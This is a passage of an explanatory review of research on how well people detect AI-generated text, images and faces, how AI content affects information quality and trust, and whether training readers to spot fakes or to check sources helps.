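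*AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study for the search-marketing company Graphite, measured such changes by comparing 10,000 human articles with 90,000 that nine AI models wrote on the same topics. GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often than human writers had before ChatGPT, and used a set of well-known AI signs 29% less often. If those rates hold elsewhere, an em dash is evidence that a person wrote the text, at least when the only alternative is Astra. Claude Opus 5 used em dashes about as often as people did, so they don't help distinguish its writing from a person's.

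Newer models still have recognisable habits, but different ones. GPT-6 Astra corrected imagined misunderstandings, with phrases such as "rather than" and "not simply", 12 times as often as people did, and Claude Opus 5 used the pattern "less like a ... and more like" about 105 times as often as people. About 65% of the signs Druck found were unique to one family of models. Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, made by the same company, shared only 45% of theirs.

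This may explain why one of Russell's experts, who relied heavily on words typical of AI writing and had never used Claude, did worse on Claude's articles. The expert's hit rate fell from 96.7% to 80%, and the false alarm rate rose from zero to 30%. Readers who have learned the signs of one model will probably need to learn new ones as they encounter other models.

The clues also become less reliable as human writing changes. The Wikipedia page cites research suggesting that people have begun to pick up chatbots' vocabulary, even in conversational podcasts. Readers who look for those words will therefore mistake more human writing for AI writing. When Russell's experts wrongly called a human article AI-generated, they already cited vocabulary in 31% of their explanations, typically a word like "delve" or "crucial".

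Publishing a list of signs can also help people hide their use of AI, since they can tell a model to avoid everything on it. When Russell and colleagues told a model to avoid the signs in their guidebook, the text didn't fool the majority of the experts, but it made them less confident. The Wikipedia page warns editors against simply removing the signs from a suspicious article, because invented facts or false citations may remain and become harder to find.

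### Intelligence, habits and confidence

Ordinary readers also differ, though much less than Russell's two groups did. Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024), in *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, tested 187 people on texts of the kind found on blogs and social media. The participants' average d′ was 0.40, higher for general topics (0.54) than for science (0.21). The top 10% were right more than 70% of the time, though luck probably helped some of them.

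People who scored higher on a test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, were better at recognising AI text. The reported figures imply a correlation of about 0.3, so intelligence would explain about 9% of the variation between participants, although Chein and colleagues call the relationship strong. Empathy made no measurable difference. Jakesch and colleagues found no demographic group that did better. Loth and colleagues found a link with familiarity with fake news, but it may reflect suspicion more than skill.

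In an exploratory analysis, heavy users of smartphones and social media were more likely to mistake AI text for human writing. Their overall sensitivity wasn't clearly lower, so heavy use may affect their bias towards answering "human" more than their ability to tell the two apart. Still, the result suggests that seeing a lot of AI text isn't enough to learn to recognise it. Social media users seldom find out which posts came from a model, so they lack the feedback that people always have when they write with AI.

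Confidence is a poor guide to skill. Russell's non-experts did little better than guessing, yet they rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average, only slightly below the experts' 4.39. In the poetry experiment, more confident readers were slightly more likely to be wrong. Russell's experts did become less sure as the task got harder. Their average confidence fell to 4.21 on o1-pro's articles, and when the model had instructions to avoid known signs of AI writing, they gave 15% of their answers the lowest possible confidence rating.

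## What does AI-generated content do to the quality of information and to trust?

As AI-generated text has spread, web pages have become more alike in content and more cheerful in tone. One study found no matching rise in factual errors, but its sample of pages was so small that it could easily have missed one. Journalists and fact-checkers have documented many AI-generated sites that publish false stories. Readers who respond by suspecting everything make different mistakes, such as accusing writers of using AI for books that came out years before ChatGPT.

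### Six common beliefs about AI text

Dolezal and colleagues, who estimated how many new websites contain AI text, also tested six common beliefs about its effects. They asked 853 US adults whether they agreed with these beliefs, with about 300 people answering about each one. They then looked for a measurable sign of each effect in 33 monthly samples of new websites and checked whether it was stronger in months with more AI text. In the table, ρ is the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least that strong if there were no real relationship.

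| Belief about what happens as AI text spreads | Adults who agree | What the researchers measured | ρ | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The range of ideas shrinks | 60.9% | Similarity of meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| Writing becomes artificially cheerful | 72.0% | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| People meet more factual errors | 65.1% or 75.1% | Share of checked claims that were false | −0.19 | 0.27 |
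| Articles link to fewer sources | 69.9% | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 |
| Text becomes longer and emptier | 60.7% | How far a file of the text can shrink | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| Individual styles disappear | 83.0% | Overlap in three-letter sequences | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The table gives two figures for factual errors because the published shares (75.1% agree, 14.3% neutral, 20.6% disagree) add up to 110%. A single wrong digit would explain this, and a majority agreed whichever digit is wrong.

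Most people therefore agreed with all six statements, while the web samples clearly supported only two. But every statement describes something bad, so people who dislike AI, or who tend to agree with any survey statement, would accept them all. Among those who took a side, people with an unfavourable view of AI agreed in 91.3% of their answers, compared with 71.1% for everyone else.

The two significant results are less dramatic than they sound. Pages with AI text were 33% more similar to each other than other pages were, but the scores were 0.070 and 0.053 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, so two randomly chosen AI pages have very little in common. The average score for positive tone was about twice as high on AI pages (0.70 against 0.34). But AI text is most common on commercial sites, which praise their products whether a person or an AI writes the text. Part of both gaps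 may therefore come from who uses AI rather than from how models write. Comparing AI and human pages of the same kind, on the same subjects, would help to separate these two explanations.

The correlations have a similar problem. AI text became steadily more common between 2022 and 2025, so anything else that grew over those years would correlate with it. An increase in online shops, for example, could make the web more cheerful even if AI text had no effect.

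The four non-significant results don't rule out change, because with 33 months of data a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant. The 95% confidence interval for uniform style runs from about −0.11 to 0.54, which includes the 0.47 found for similarity of meaning. The results therefore don't support the conclusion that ideas have converged while styles have not.

Some of the measures also test only part of the belief. File compression detects repeated phrases, but a fluent paragraph with no substance may compress no better than an informative one. Overlap in three-letter sequences depends on a page's subject and vocabulary as well as its author's voice.

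### Why the test for factual errors is weak

To look for errors, Dolezal and colleagues had an AI model pick out up to five checkable claims from each page. Fifty recruits then searched for evidence and marked each claim as supported, refuted, conflicting or impossible to settle. Only refuted claims counted as errors.

According to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, each recruit checked five articles, so the test covered only about 250 websites. If these were spread evenly over the 33 months, each month had seven or eight sites and at most 38 claims.

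Such a test can miss a large difference in accuracy. Suppose that 10% of claims on human-written pages and 20% of claims on AI pages are false. As the AI share of new sites rose from zero to 35%, the overall share of false claims would rise from 10% to 13.5%. But with 38 claims a month, chance would typically move the monthly figure by about 5 percentage points in either direction, so a study of this size would find a significant correlation only about one time in five.

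The test also missed claims that are too vague to refute. The Decoder quotes Jonas Dolezal saying that AI could be "quietly increasing the volume of unverifiable claims". The survey asked people about errors they personally encounter, whereas the web samples gave an unread blog the same weight as a popular site. People could therefore be right that they see more errors even if the average new website is no less accurate than before.

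### Sites that publish false or worthless information

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, keeps the best-known list of AI-generated ones. It found 49 in its first count in 2023, according to *The rise of AI-generated news websites* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health). *Watch Out* (O'Connor, 2024) reports that the list had grown to 1,121 by November 2024. By March 2026 it had 3,006 sites in 16 languages.

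NewsGuard (2026) puts current growth at 300 to 500 sites a month, compared with an average of about 120 between the last two counts. Better searching may explain some of the acceleration, since NewsGuard now uses a Pangram detector to find candidates before its analysts review them. The list is probably far from complete. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) describes a search that found more than 15,000 French sites alone, though perhaps under a looser definition.

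NewsGuard lists a site if AI produces a substantial part of its content, the site doesn't clearly disclose this, and an average reader would assume that people wrote it. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, the company's tracking page by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, adds a fourth condition, strong evidence that nobody properly checks the articles, such as chatbot error messages left in the text. A site can meet all these conditions without publishing anything false, so the 3,006 listed sites aren't necessarily all misinformation sites. NewsGuard sells the list to advertisers and others, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem.

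Some of the listed sites have published false stories. In October 2025, one called News 24 claimed that Coca-Cola had threatened to cancel its Super Bowl sponsorship over the choice of the rapper Bad Bunny for the half-time show, but Coca-Cola doesn't sponsor the Super Bowl. The page carried advertisements for well-known companies, including Expedia and AT&T. Another site, CitizenWatchReport, falsely claimed that two US senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine, and Russian state media repeated the story. NewsGuard links 358 of the sites, about 12%, to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation that imitates local newspapers.

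Other publishers exploit the reputation of real news sites. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes how Brown Brothers Media bought struggling publications and filled them with thousands of AI-generated articles a month. In 2025 the company claimed 50 million page views a month, a figure that outsiders can't easily verify. In a follow-up, Harrison Dupré and Christian report that the articles, published under the names of invented experts, contained plagiarism and fabrications. The sites, which included *Space Daily* and *Silicon Canals*, often appeared at the top of Google News. The company stopped publishing, at least temporarily, after the investigation.

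A product review is meant to give the judgement of someone who has used the product. Without that judgement, it can be worthless even if every statement in it is true. Employees of AdVon, a company that supplied reviews to publishers, said they never tried any of the products, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception. Indicator estimates that AdVon's AI tool produced between 10,000 and 90,000 reviews for more than 150 publishers. A passage from the original investigation on downes.ca describes a list of the best yoga mats credited to an invented *Sports Illustrated* writer, with "AI" entered as the article's source.

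Much of the documented deception in health is advertising. Indicator reported in March 2025 that AI-generated videos promoting bogus cures for erectile dysfunction had reached millions of people on TikTok. Techdirt describes apparently AI-generated doctors and patients in advertisements for the telehealth company Medvi. An invented doctor misleads people about who is giving the advice, even when the advice is sound.

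False content also reaches people through social media. Lead Stories' *Good Morning Vietspam* (2026) reports that a network of more than 750 Facebook pages posted AI-generated stories aimed at Belgians. O'Leary (2026), in *What's the harm?*, describes 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation that people had seen tens of millions of times.

These cases are consistent with the web-wide result. Investigators look for harmful sites, so their cases can't show how accurate AI-generated content usually is. A random sample of 250 sites would probably contain few or none of the sites on NewsGuard's list, so it would miss the damage that a small number of popular ones can do.

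### Missing AI content and suspecting everything

Readers can mistake AI-generated content for human work, or suspect that human work is AI-generated. Being more suspicious of everything makes the first error less common but the second more common.

Suspicion is also an inefficient way to avoid false information. In the earlier example of 400 pages, suppose that 20% of the 100 AI pages and 10% of the 300 human ones contain a serious error. That makes 50 faulty pages, or 12.5% of the total. If the first judge, with a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 50%, ignores every page that looks AI-generated, this removes 210 pages, 183 of them without serious errors, and 12.1% of the remaining pages are still faulty. Even a judge who recognised every AI page could only reduce the figure to 10%, because people wrote 30 of the 50 faulty pages.

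### Accusations in book reviews

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* shows how people express suspicion when no researcher has asked them about AI. It analyses 863 one- to three-star Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers in eight categories. An AI model flagged 38 of the reviews (4.4%) for suggesting that AI had written the book. The rate was 35.1% for books about generative AI and at most 5.7% in the other categories. The 13 accusations in the generative AI category were all about three titles.

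The study deliberately collected harsh reviews, mainly those that other customers had voted most helpful, so its figures don't measure how many readers are suspicious.

Two of the 38 flagged reviews did not allege AI use. Of the other 36, seven gave no evidence, eight mainly cited the prose style, and seven mainly cited shallow content. Only seven relied mainly on something more concrete, such as visible AI images or an author who didn't seem to exist. At least two of the accusations are almost certainly wrong, because the books came out in 2018 and 2019. One reviewer complained that "most of this book is either AI generated", apparently meaning that it was badly written.

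Readers may be more likely to blame AI for a book's faults when the book is about AI. Among reviews that complained strongly about shallow content, 13.0% also blamed AI if the book was about AI or machine learning, compared with 4.4% for books on gardening, history and self-help. Readers of AI books may already have had AI on their minds, or those books may contain more AI-generated text. These explanations can't be separated in this study because nobody knows which books a model wrote.

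People who write formulaic books seem particularly likely to be accused of using AI. Guides to computer-security exams attracted six such accusations, none based on concrete evidence. These guides follow the published exam objectives, so they would probably sound standardised whoever wrote them.

Accusations that a book is AI-written deserve more weight when several reviewers independently point to concrete evidence. Eight books in the study drew at least two accusations, and reviewers of four of them cited such evidence. Suspicion didn't seem to hurt a book's sales rank, but the study included only books that were already bestsellers. One book averaged 4.1 stars across 4,603 ratings and reviews, although half of its 18 most prominent critical reviews accused it of being AI-written.

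### How AI help changes a reader's view of the writer

Readers who don't suspect AI use can also form a false impression of the writer. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs about three political proposals. An AI model then wrote another version of each paragraph, based on the person's rating of the proposal, their notes or their full paragraph. The writers could edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time. In 63% of cases, they preferred it to their own paragraph.

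More than 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. On 100-point scales, the AI-assisted paragraphs seemed 23.4 points more informative and 9.5 points clearer, and their writers seemed 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme. Readers also thought the writers had more education and higher incomes, and the odds that they took a writer for a native English speaker were 4.1 times as high.

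The effects were smaller, but still present, when the model worked from the person's full paragraph. Most writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, but warning them that AI tends to have this effect didn't make them edit more. Röttger and colleagues reduced the effect by 55% by generating several drafts and choosing the one closest to the writer's own stance. But fewer writers preferred the drafts chosen this way, perhaps partly because these drafts also made them seem less confident and clear.

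To measure trust, the researchers gave 802 readers 20 pence each and let them pass some of it to a paragraph's author. The author would receive three times that amount and could send some back, so a larger payment showed more trust. Readers gave AI-assisted writers 1.56 pence more on average. In another test, with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs shifted opinions by 1.41 points more than human ones on a 100-point scale.

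Both effects were larger where AI had changed the impression of the writer most. Where the impression had changed little, readers gave only 0.58 pence more, and the AI text was no more persuasive. But AI changed impressions most when the person's own paragraph was weak, so these comparisons were often between polished and poor writing. A good human editor might have a similar effect. The experiments show that AI help can increase trust in a writer, but they don't show that the writers who used it deserved less trust.

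### What doubt does to news readers

Drawing attention to AI fakes can make people trust real news less without making them read less of it. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues showed randomly selected readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a major German newspaper, material about how hard it is to distinguish real images from AI-generated ones. This raised concern about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations and lowered trust in news, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, by 0.1 standard deviations.

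Yet these readers made 2.5% more daily visits to the newspaper's digital content immediately afterwards. Five months later, the share who still subscribed was 1.1% higher, equivalent to about a third fewer cancellations. These figures imply that cancellations fell from roughly 3% of subscribers to 2%.

Campante and colleagues explain this by arguing that as fakes become more common, a reliable newspaper becomes more useful compared with the alternatives, even if readers trust it slightly less. This is plausible for people who already read a well-known newspaper, but an honest new website without a reputation might lose both trust and visitors. Being fooled by a fake might also have a stronger effect than the reminder did. One of the four researchers works for the newspaper, according to their conference slides.

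Doubt about a single picture may also affect trust in a news outlet. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, by Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2,870 British adults saw the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a similar AI-generated image. Average demand for the outlet's newsletter hardly differed between the two groups. But many people believed that the real photograph was AI-generated, and those who did were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter or to rate the outlet highly.

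Adena and colleagues conclude that beliefs drive behaviour, but their experiment randomly assigned the images, not the beliefs. People who already disliked the outlet may have been quicker to suspect its pictures, in which case their distrust would partly explain the belief.

### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is the advantage that dishonest people gain because the public knows that fakes exist. For example, a politician can dismiss a genuine, damaging recording by plausibly claiming that AI generated it.

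The recognition experiments suggest that some people would believe such a denial. In the recent video tests, viewers called between 23% and 37% of real clips AI-generated. These figures probably overstate everyday doubt, because the viewers knew that some clips were fake and usually saw only a few seconds of silent video. A real scandal may also come with witnesses, other recordings or a reporter who can explain where the evidence came from, so the denial should work best when the only evidence is a single clip of unknown origin.

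Dolezal and colleagues suggest that AI-generated text could lead to the liar's dividend and to "reality apathy", in which people discount everything they see online, but they didn't test either. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* experiment offers indirect support, since a reminder about fake images lowered trust in genuine news. However, the drop was small, and nobody in the experiment was trying to deny real evidence.

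Public warnings that anything could be fake risk helping liars, who want people to believe the same thing. A warning that makes people more suspicious without improving their judgement would stop some people being fooled by fakes, but it would also make more real evidence easy to dismiss.

### Benefits for writers and readers

AI assistance can also help people take part in public discussion. Dolezal and colleagues say it can help people who write in a second language or have limited literacy, and readers who need a summary of a complicated document or a translation into a language with little material online. They don't measure these benefits, but Röttger and colleagues found that AI help made writers seem more confident. The gain was 18.3 points for people whose own paragraphs made them seem unusually unconfident, and only 2.6 points for those who already seemed confident.

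Whether this counts as distortion depends on how accurate readers' impressions would be without the editing. If readers underestimate an engineer's knowledge because of her grammar in a second language, an edited version may give them a more accurate impression of her. The same tool makes their impression less accurate when it makes a careless argument look well informed. Röttger and colleagues also warn that the advantage goes to people with access to AI, and that good writing may become a weaker sign of competence.

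People writing in a second language may be suspected of using AI even when they haven't. One reviewer in the Amazon study couldn't decide whether a computer-security guide was AI slop, badly edited, or the work of someone whose first language wasn't English.

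## Can people be trained to spot AI-generated content?

Short training usually makes people slightly better at recognising AI-generated content, at least for the next few minutes. Part of the reported improvement comes from people answering "AI" more often, and one study's headline figure doesn't measure the effect of its training. Researchers have rarely tested people again weeks later, and the main experiments didn't check whether the skill carries over to content from newer models.

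### Learning from mistakes with text

An early attempt at training had little effect. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) gave people one of three short lessons before asking them to recognise text by GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT. The lessons were advice on useful and misleading signs, labelled examples with explanations, and a human text and an AI text to compare. Accuracy reached only about 55%. According to *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), all three lessons helped somewhat, but only the labelled examples had a significant effect.

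Milička and colleagues tested feedback without a lesson. They randomly assigned 254 Czech speakers, mostly young and university-educated, to two groups, and told one group after each answer whether it was correct. Participants saw 17 pairs of passages, each passage about 100 words long, and had to pick the human-written one in each pair. Both passages continued the same text, one written by its original author and the other by GPT-4o.

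People with feedback were right 65.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 62.4% to 67.8%), compared with 55.4% (52.0% to 58.7%) for people without it. Because the passages came in pairs, a greater tendency to suspect AI can't explain the difference. The scores correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.55 with feedback and 0.19 without it. An unbiased reader with those sensitivities would be right about 61% and 54% of the time, respectively, when judging single texts.

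The 65.1% average probably understates how well people could do by the end, because it includes answers they gave before they had learned anything. With feedback, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% per trial. At that average, this implies an improvement from roughly 55% correct on the first pair to 74% on the last, although the actual scores fluctuated a lot around that trend. The group without feedback showed no clear change.

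Feedback also corrected misplaced confidence. Average confidence was almost the same with feedback (4.2 out of 7) as without it (4.3). But people without feedback made more mistakes the surer they felt, and they were right less than half the time when they chose the highest confidence rating. People who received feedback were usually right when they felt very sure, although the link between confidence and accuracy in this group fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.086). The evidence that feedback removed false confidence is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made confidence a reliable sign of accuracy.

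Much of the false confidence probably came from the mistaken belief that the text that is easier to read is the human one. Without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were 7.9 times as high when a participant found the human passage easier to read. With feedback, they were 3.4 times as high, so participants still relied on this belief, but less. Participants without feedback also expected AI to write in a formal, static style, like an administrative document. A few of them were wrong on most pairs, presumably because they kept applying a bad rule, but nobody in the feedback group did that badly.

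The participants may have learned specifically to look for repetition. Milička and colleagues set GPT-4o to pick its most probable next word at every step, which tends to make text repetitive. In the example they print, a mushroom expert begins one sentence after another with "I love". A chatbot on its usual settings repeats itself less, so looking for repetition would be less useful there. The study used no other model and did not retest participants later.

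### A lesson for intelligence analysts

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* tested a lesson on spotting AI-generated images. In 2024, 32 analysts employed by the US government judged 40 pictures, attended a 30-minute online presentation, and then judged 40 more. The presentation used 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones to explain five kinds of fault: impossible anatomy, an over-polished style, objects that could not work, wrong shadows or reflections, and scenes that make no cultural or historical sense. It also warned the analysts not to rely on any single sign.

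The paper reports that accuracy rose by 9 percentage points overall, by 14 on real photographs and by 4 on AI-generated images, and concludes that the lesson mainly helped people recognise real photographs. However, these figures don't measure the lesson's effect. One group of analysts judged image set A before the lesson and set B after it, and the other group did the reverse. The table gives each group's accuracy before and after the lesson, calculated from the paper's rounded results.

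| Images | Set A, then set B | Set B, then set A | Published gain | Average gain of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72% → 73% | 68% → 78% | 9 points | 5.5 points |
| Real photographs | 67% → 63% | 61% → 71% | 14 points | 3 points |
| AI-generated | 78% → 84% | 77% → 87% | 4 points | 8 points |

The published gain is one group's change minus the other's. Both groups attended the lesson, so the subtraction removes the lesson's effect and leaves the difference in difficulty between the two sets of images. Averaging the two changes instead cancels that difference and leaves the lesson's effect, about 5.5 points. The lesson therefore seems to have helped more with AI-generated images than with real ones, which is the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

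Other results in the paper are consistent with the lower figure. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points among analysts with no experience of digital forensics, 5.4 points among those with less than a year and 2.0 points among those with more, and the three groups were about the same size. The reported gain of 39.8 points on portraits and the reported losses on full-body and group pictures have the same problem as the headline figure, so they don't show which pictures the lesson helped with.

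The lesson improved the analysts' ability to tell the two kinds of image apart. Their sensitivity (d′), which measures this ability, rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003) in the paper's separate analysis of sensitivity, which averages the two groups correctly. The analysts also became slightly more inclined to answer "AI", but that change could easily be due to chance.

In practice the benefit is modest. If a quarter of the images the analysts saw were AI-generated, about 42% of their "AI-generated" labels would be correct before the lesson and about 46% after it. They took the second test straight after the lesson, on images from generators of the same period, so nobody knows how they would have done a month later or with newer images.

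### Faces and people who are very good with them

Training can make people much more willing to call a face fake. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary people and super-recognisers, who score far above average on tests of remembering and matching faces. The AI faces came from StyleGAN3, a generative adversarial network. The training took about five minutes. It pointed out faults such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or hair that met the face oddly, then gave people ten practice faces with feedback.

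| Group | AI faces recognised | d′, single faces | Correct choices, pairs of faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 0.02 | 54% |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 0.74 | 64% |
| Ordinary people, untrained | 31% | −0.49 | 42% |
| Ordinary people, trained | 51% | −0.07 | 48% |

After training, ordinary people recognised 20 percentage points more of the AI faces. The average sensitivity (d′) and response bias imply that well over half of this gain came from answering "not real" more readily. The rest came from greater sensitivity, and people also did better when choosing between two faces, where being readier to answer "not real" doesn't help. But training only brought them up to the level of guessing. They no longer found AI faces more real than real ones, but they still couldn't tell the two apart.

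Super-recognisers gained about as much in sensitivity, and ended up clearly better than chance because they started higher. Gray and colleagues suggest that super-recognisers use something other than visible faults, since otherwise a lesson about faults would have taught them less.

The table compares trained and untrained groups made up of different people, not the same people before and after training. The trained groups looked at each single face for nearly twice as long, an average of 3.0 seconds against 1.6 among ordinary people. Some of the benefit may come from looking more carefully, which people might also do if asked to take their time.

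Training people mostly on fakes may make them suspicious of real images. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, summarised in the analyst study, training raised accuracy on AI faces by nearly 20 percentage points but lowered it on real faces by 5. Chen and colleagues attributed the drop to the lack of real faces in the training. The seven real photographs in the analysts' lesson contained ordinary flaws, such as those from file compression, to show that a strange detail doesn't prove a picture is AI-generated.

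A more recent method trains people to judge the whole face instead of looking for individual faults. Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* reports that researchers directed participants' attention to six qualities: distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. AI faces tend to be more symmetrical, proportional and attractive than real ones, but untrained people often take these qualities as signs of a real person. All the participants improved, and the best came close to a perfect score.

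A second team repeated the training in another country with similar results. The University of Victoria's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* reports that accuracy rose by "nearly 30 per cent" in under an hour, but it is unclear whether this is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. From a starting point of 50%, a relative increase would bring accuracy to about 65%, and a percentage-point rise would bring it to about 80%.

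### Lists, examples, games and quizzes

Training seems to help on average, but pooled results can't show which kind works best. *As good as chance*, the preprint of the meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues, gives an average accuracy of 65.1% (interval 55.2% to 74.5%) when researchers tried to improve people's performance, compared with 55.5% overall. The 65.1% combines results from feedback training, help from AI, and fakes whose distortions software had exaggerated, so it isn't an estimate for training alone. Stockner and colleagues found a similar average of 62.2% in experiments that aimed to improve detection of fake faces.

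A direct comparison needs to give different people different training and then test them all on the same material. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, did this with 1,112 Americans and repeated the experiment with 561 more. They compared no training with five short formats:

- Written tips about the same five kinds of fault that the analysts learned.
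- The same tips, each with an AI-generated example image.
- A timed game in which people earned points for clicking on the fault in each of those images.
- A quiz of five real and five AI-generated images, with feedback on each answer but no tips.
- A short explanation of how image generators work.

Tips with example images worked best. In the main experiment, people who saw them recognised 74.3% of AI-generated images, while people who had no training recognised 61.3%. Written tips alone raised the figure to 68.8%. The other three training formats, including a game, made no significant difference in the main experiment, although the game did in the repeat experiment.

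The training tested by Geissler and colleagues may have made people more sceptical of real images. They conclude that it didn't, but nearly all the relevant tests were inconclusive. In the main experiment, accuracy on real images was 84.0% without training and 80.0% after tips with examples, a drop that could be due to chance. In the repeat experiment, the training game raised accuracy on AI-generated images by about 9 percentage points and lowered it on real ones by about 8.5, so players had mostly learned to answer "fake" more often.

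Calculating d′ from each group's average scores separates skill from suspicion:

| Training | Main, straight after | Repeat, straight after | Main, two weeks later | Repeat, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.28 | 1.45 | 1.25 | 1.29 |
| Written tips | 1.44 | 1.60 | 1.35 | 1.40 |
| Tips with example images | 1.49 | 1.84 | 1.33 | 1.45 |
| Game | 1.30 | 1.43 | 1.23 | 1.50 |
| Quiz with feedback | 1.26 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 1.57 |
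| Explanation of image generators | 1.36 | 1.43 | 1.25 | 1.30 |

Tips with examples raised d′, a measure of how well people tell real images from fake ones, by about 0.2 in the main experiment and 0.4 in the repeat. In the main experiment, this would have raised the accuracy of someone with no bias towards answering "real" or "fake" from about 74% to about 77%. Accuracy on AI-generated images rose by much more, 13 points, because people also became more willing to answer "fake".

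The quiz had little immediate effect, although feedback had worked well for the Czech readers. One likely reason is that ten questions are too few, since people given feedback in the Czech experiment were consistently ahead only in the second half of the session. The researchers had also chosen AI-generated images for the quiz because their faults were easy to point out. Feedback teaches people most when they make mistakes, and quiz-takers may have made few on such obvious fakes.

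### How long the benefit lasts

The benefit of a single short lesson seems to fade within weeks. Two weeks after the main experiment by Geissler and colleagues, none of the trained groups recognised significantly more AI-generated images than people without training. In the repeat experiment, only tips with example images still had a significant effect: people given them recognised 77.5% of AI-generated images, compared with 68.9% for people without training. About 30% of participants in the main experiment didn't return for the second test, which made a small remaining benefit harder to detect.

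Most other studies haven't tested whether the benefits of training last. *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) reviewed 40 studies of fake video, images and audio published up to the end of 2023, and found that none of the experiments included a follow-up. Gray and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Seabrooke and colleagues in which training on AI faces still helped after at least 20 days, so longer-lasting benefits may be possible.

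The effects of practice with feedback may last longer than those of a list of clues. Someone who reads a list has to remember it and know when each item applies, and may still trust their old rules. Feedback shows people which of their own rules fail. A reader who keeps picking the smoother passage and getting it wrong has a reason to stop, and can apply that lesson without remembering a list.

The evidence for this is very weak. In both experiments by Geissler and colleagues, the quiz group had the highest d′ two weeks later, at 1.38 in the main experiment and 1.57 in the repeat. But the differences between groups could be due to chance, and the researchers did not test them. It would also be odd for a quiz that barely helped at first to help more two weeks later. The Czech experiment had no follow-up that could settle the question.

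### Whether the skill carries over to newer models

Training people to look for visible faults works only while those faults remain. Gray and colleagues describe this pattern in research on morphs, which blend photographs of two people into one face. Training helped people detect morphs with blurred hair and jawlines. When other researchers removed such obvious flaws and taught people to look for subtler ones, such as very smooth skin, the training had no effect.

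Some tips for spotting AI-generated images, such as looking for extra fingers or unreadable writing, already have the same problem. A person who still relies on them may assume an AI-generated picture is real because the hands look right, and so do worse than someone who had no training.

Training on the whole face avoids this weakness but may not work for all AI-generated faces. Gray and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI faces look average because of the way generative adversarial networks learn, so generators that work differently may not produce the same signs. In the University of Aberdeen's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*, Amy Dawel, one of the researchers, says they still need to find out whether the training "generalises to other AI-generated faces".

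Feedback doesn't automatically solve the problem either, because people who practise on one model may fail on the next, as one of Russell's expert readers did with o1-pro. But practice is easier to keep up to date than a list of signs. A quiz can add examples from each new model as it appears, and people can learn from them before anyone has found and described the new signs.

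## Does teaching people to check sources work better than teaching them to spot AI?

No study seems to have compared the two kinds of teaching directly. A few hours of lessons in source checking have made students better at recognising unreliable websites, but none of the main trials seems to have included AI-generated pages. A much shorter workshop had no significant effect in a Swedish trial that tested students three months later.

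### Reliability or origin

Someone who looks up a medical or historical fact mainly needs to know whether the page is right. Wineburg and Ziv (2024), in *What Makes Students (and the Rest of Us) Fall for AI Misinformation?*, object to telling students to watch for anything that "sounds fishy", because students rarely know enough about a subject to notice. A chatbot asked about the Battle of Lexington answered that a British soldier fired first and that two or three British soldiers died, but nobody knows who fired first, and no British soldier was killed. Recognising the chatbot's style wouldn't have told a student which details were wrong. The Prindle Institute (2023) similarly argues that relying on our own powers of observation to judge images may do more harm than good.

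Marina, Panchenko and Konovalov (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, argue that if people can learn to recognise AI text, the skill must become a core competency for teachers and students. Their main evidence is the five expert readers tested by Russell and colleagues. But those readers learned by working with AI rather than by taking a course, so their scores are weak evidence of what a class could achieve.

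Origin still matters when something's value depends on who made it, as with reviews and art. A patient's account of recovering from an illness may be medically plausible, but it is worthless as testimony if the patient never existed. People may also feel cheated if they pay for a counsellor's advice and get a chatbot's.

Stanford Law School's *When the Medium Becomes the Message and the Message Becomes Irrelevant* argues that people can end up asking whether a picture is AI-generated instead of what it means. Its example is an image of a rescued soldier that is not a photograph. The argument is reasonable for an illustration, but not for a picture that viewers take as proof that the rescue happened.

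Checking sources can also help people tell whether content is AI-generated. A search for a reviewer or a doctor may show that the person doesn't exist, which is better evidence than writing style.

### How lateral reading works

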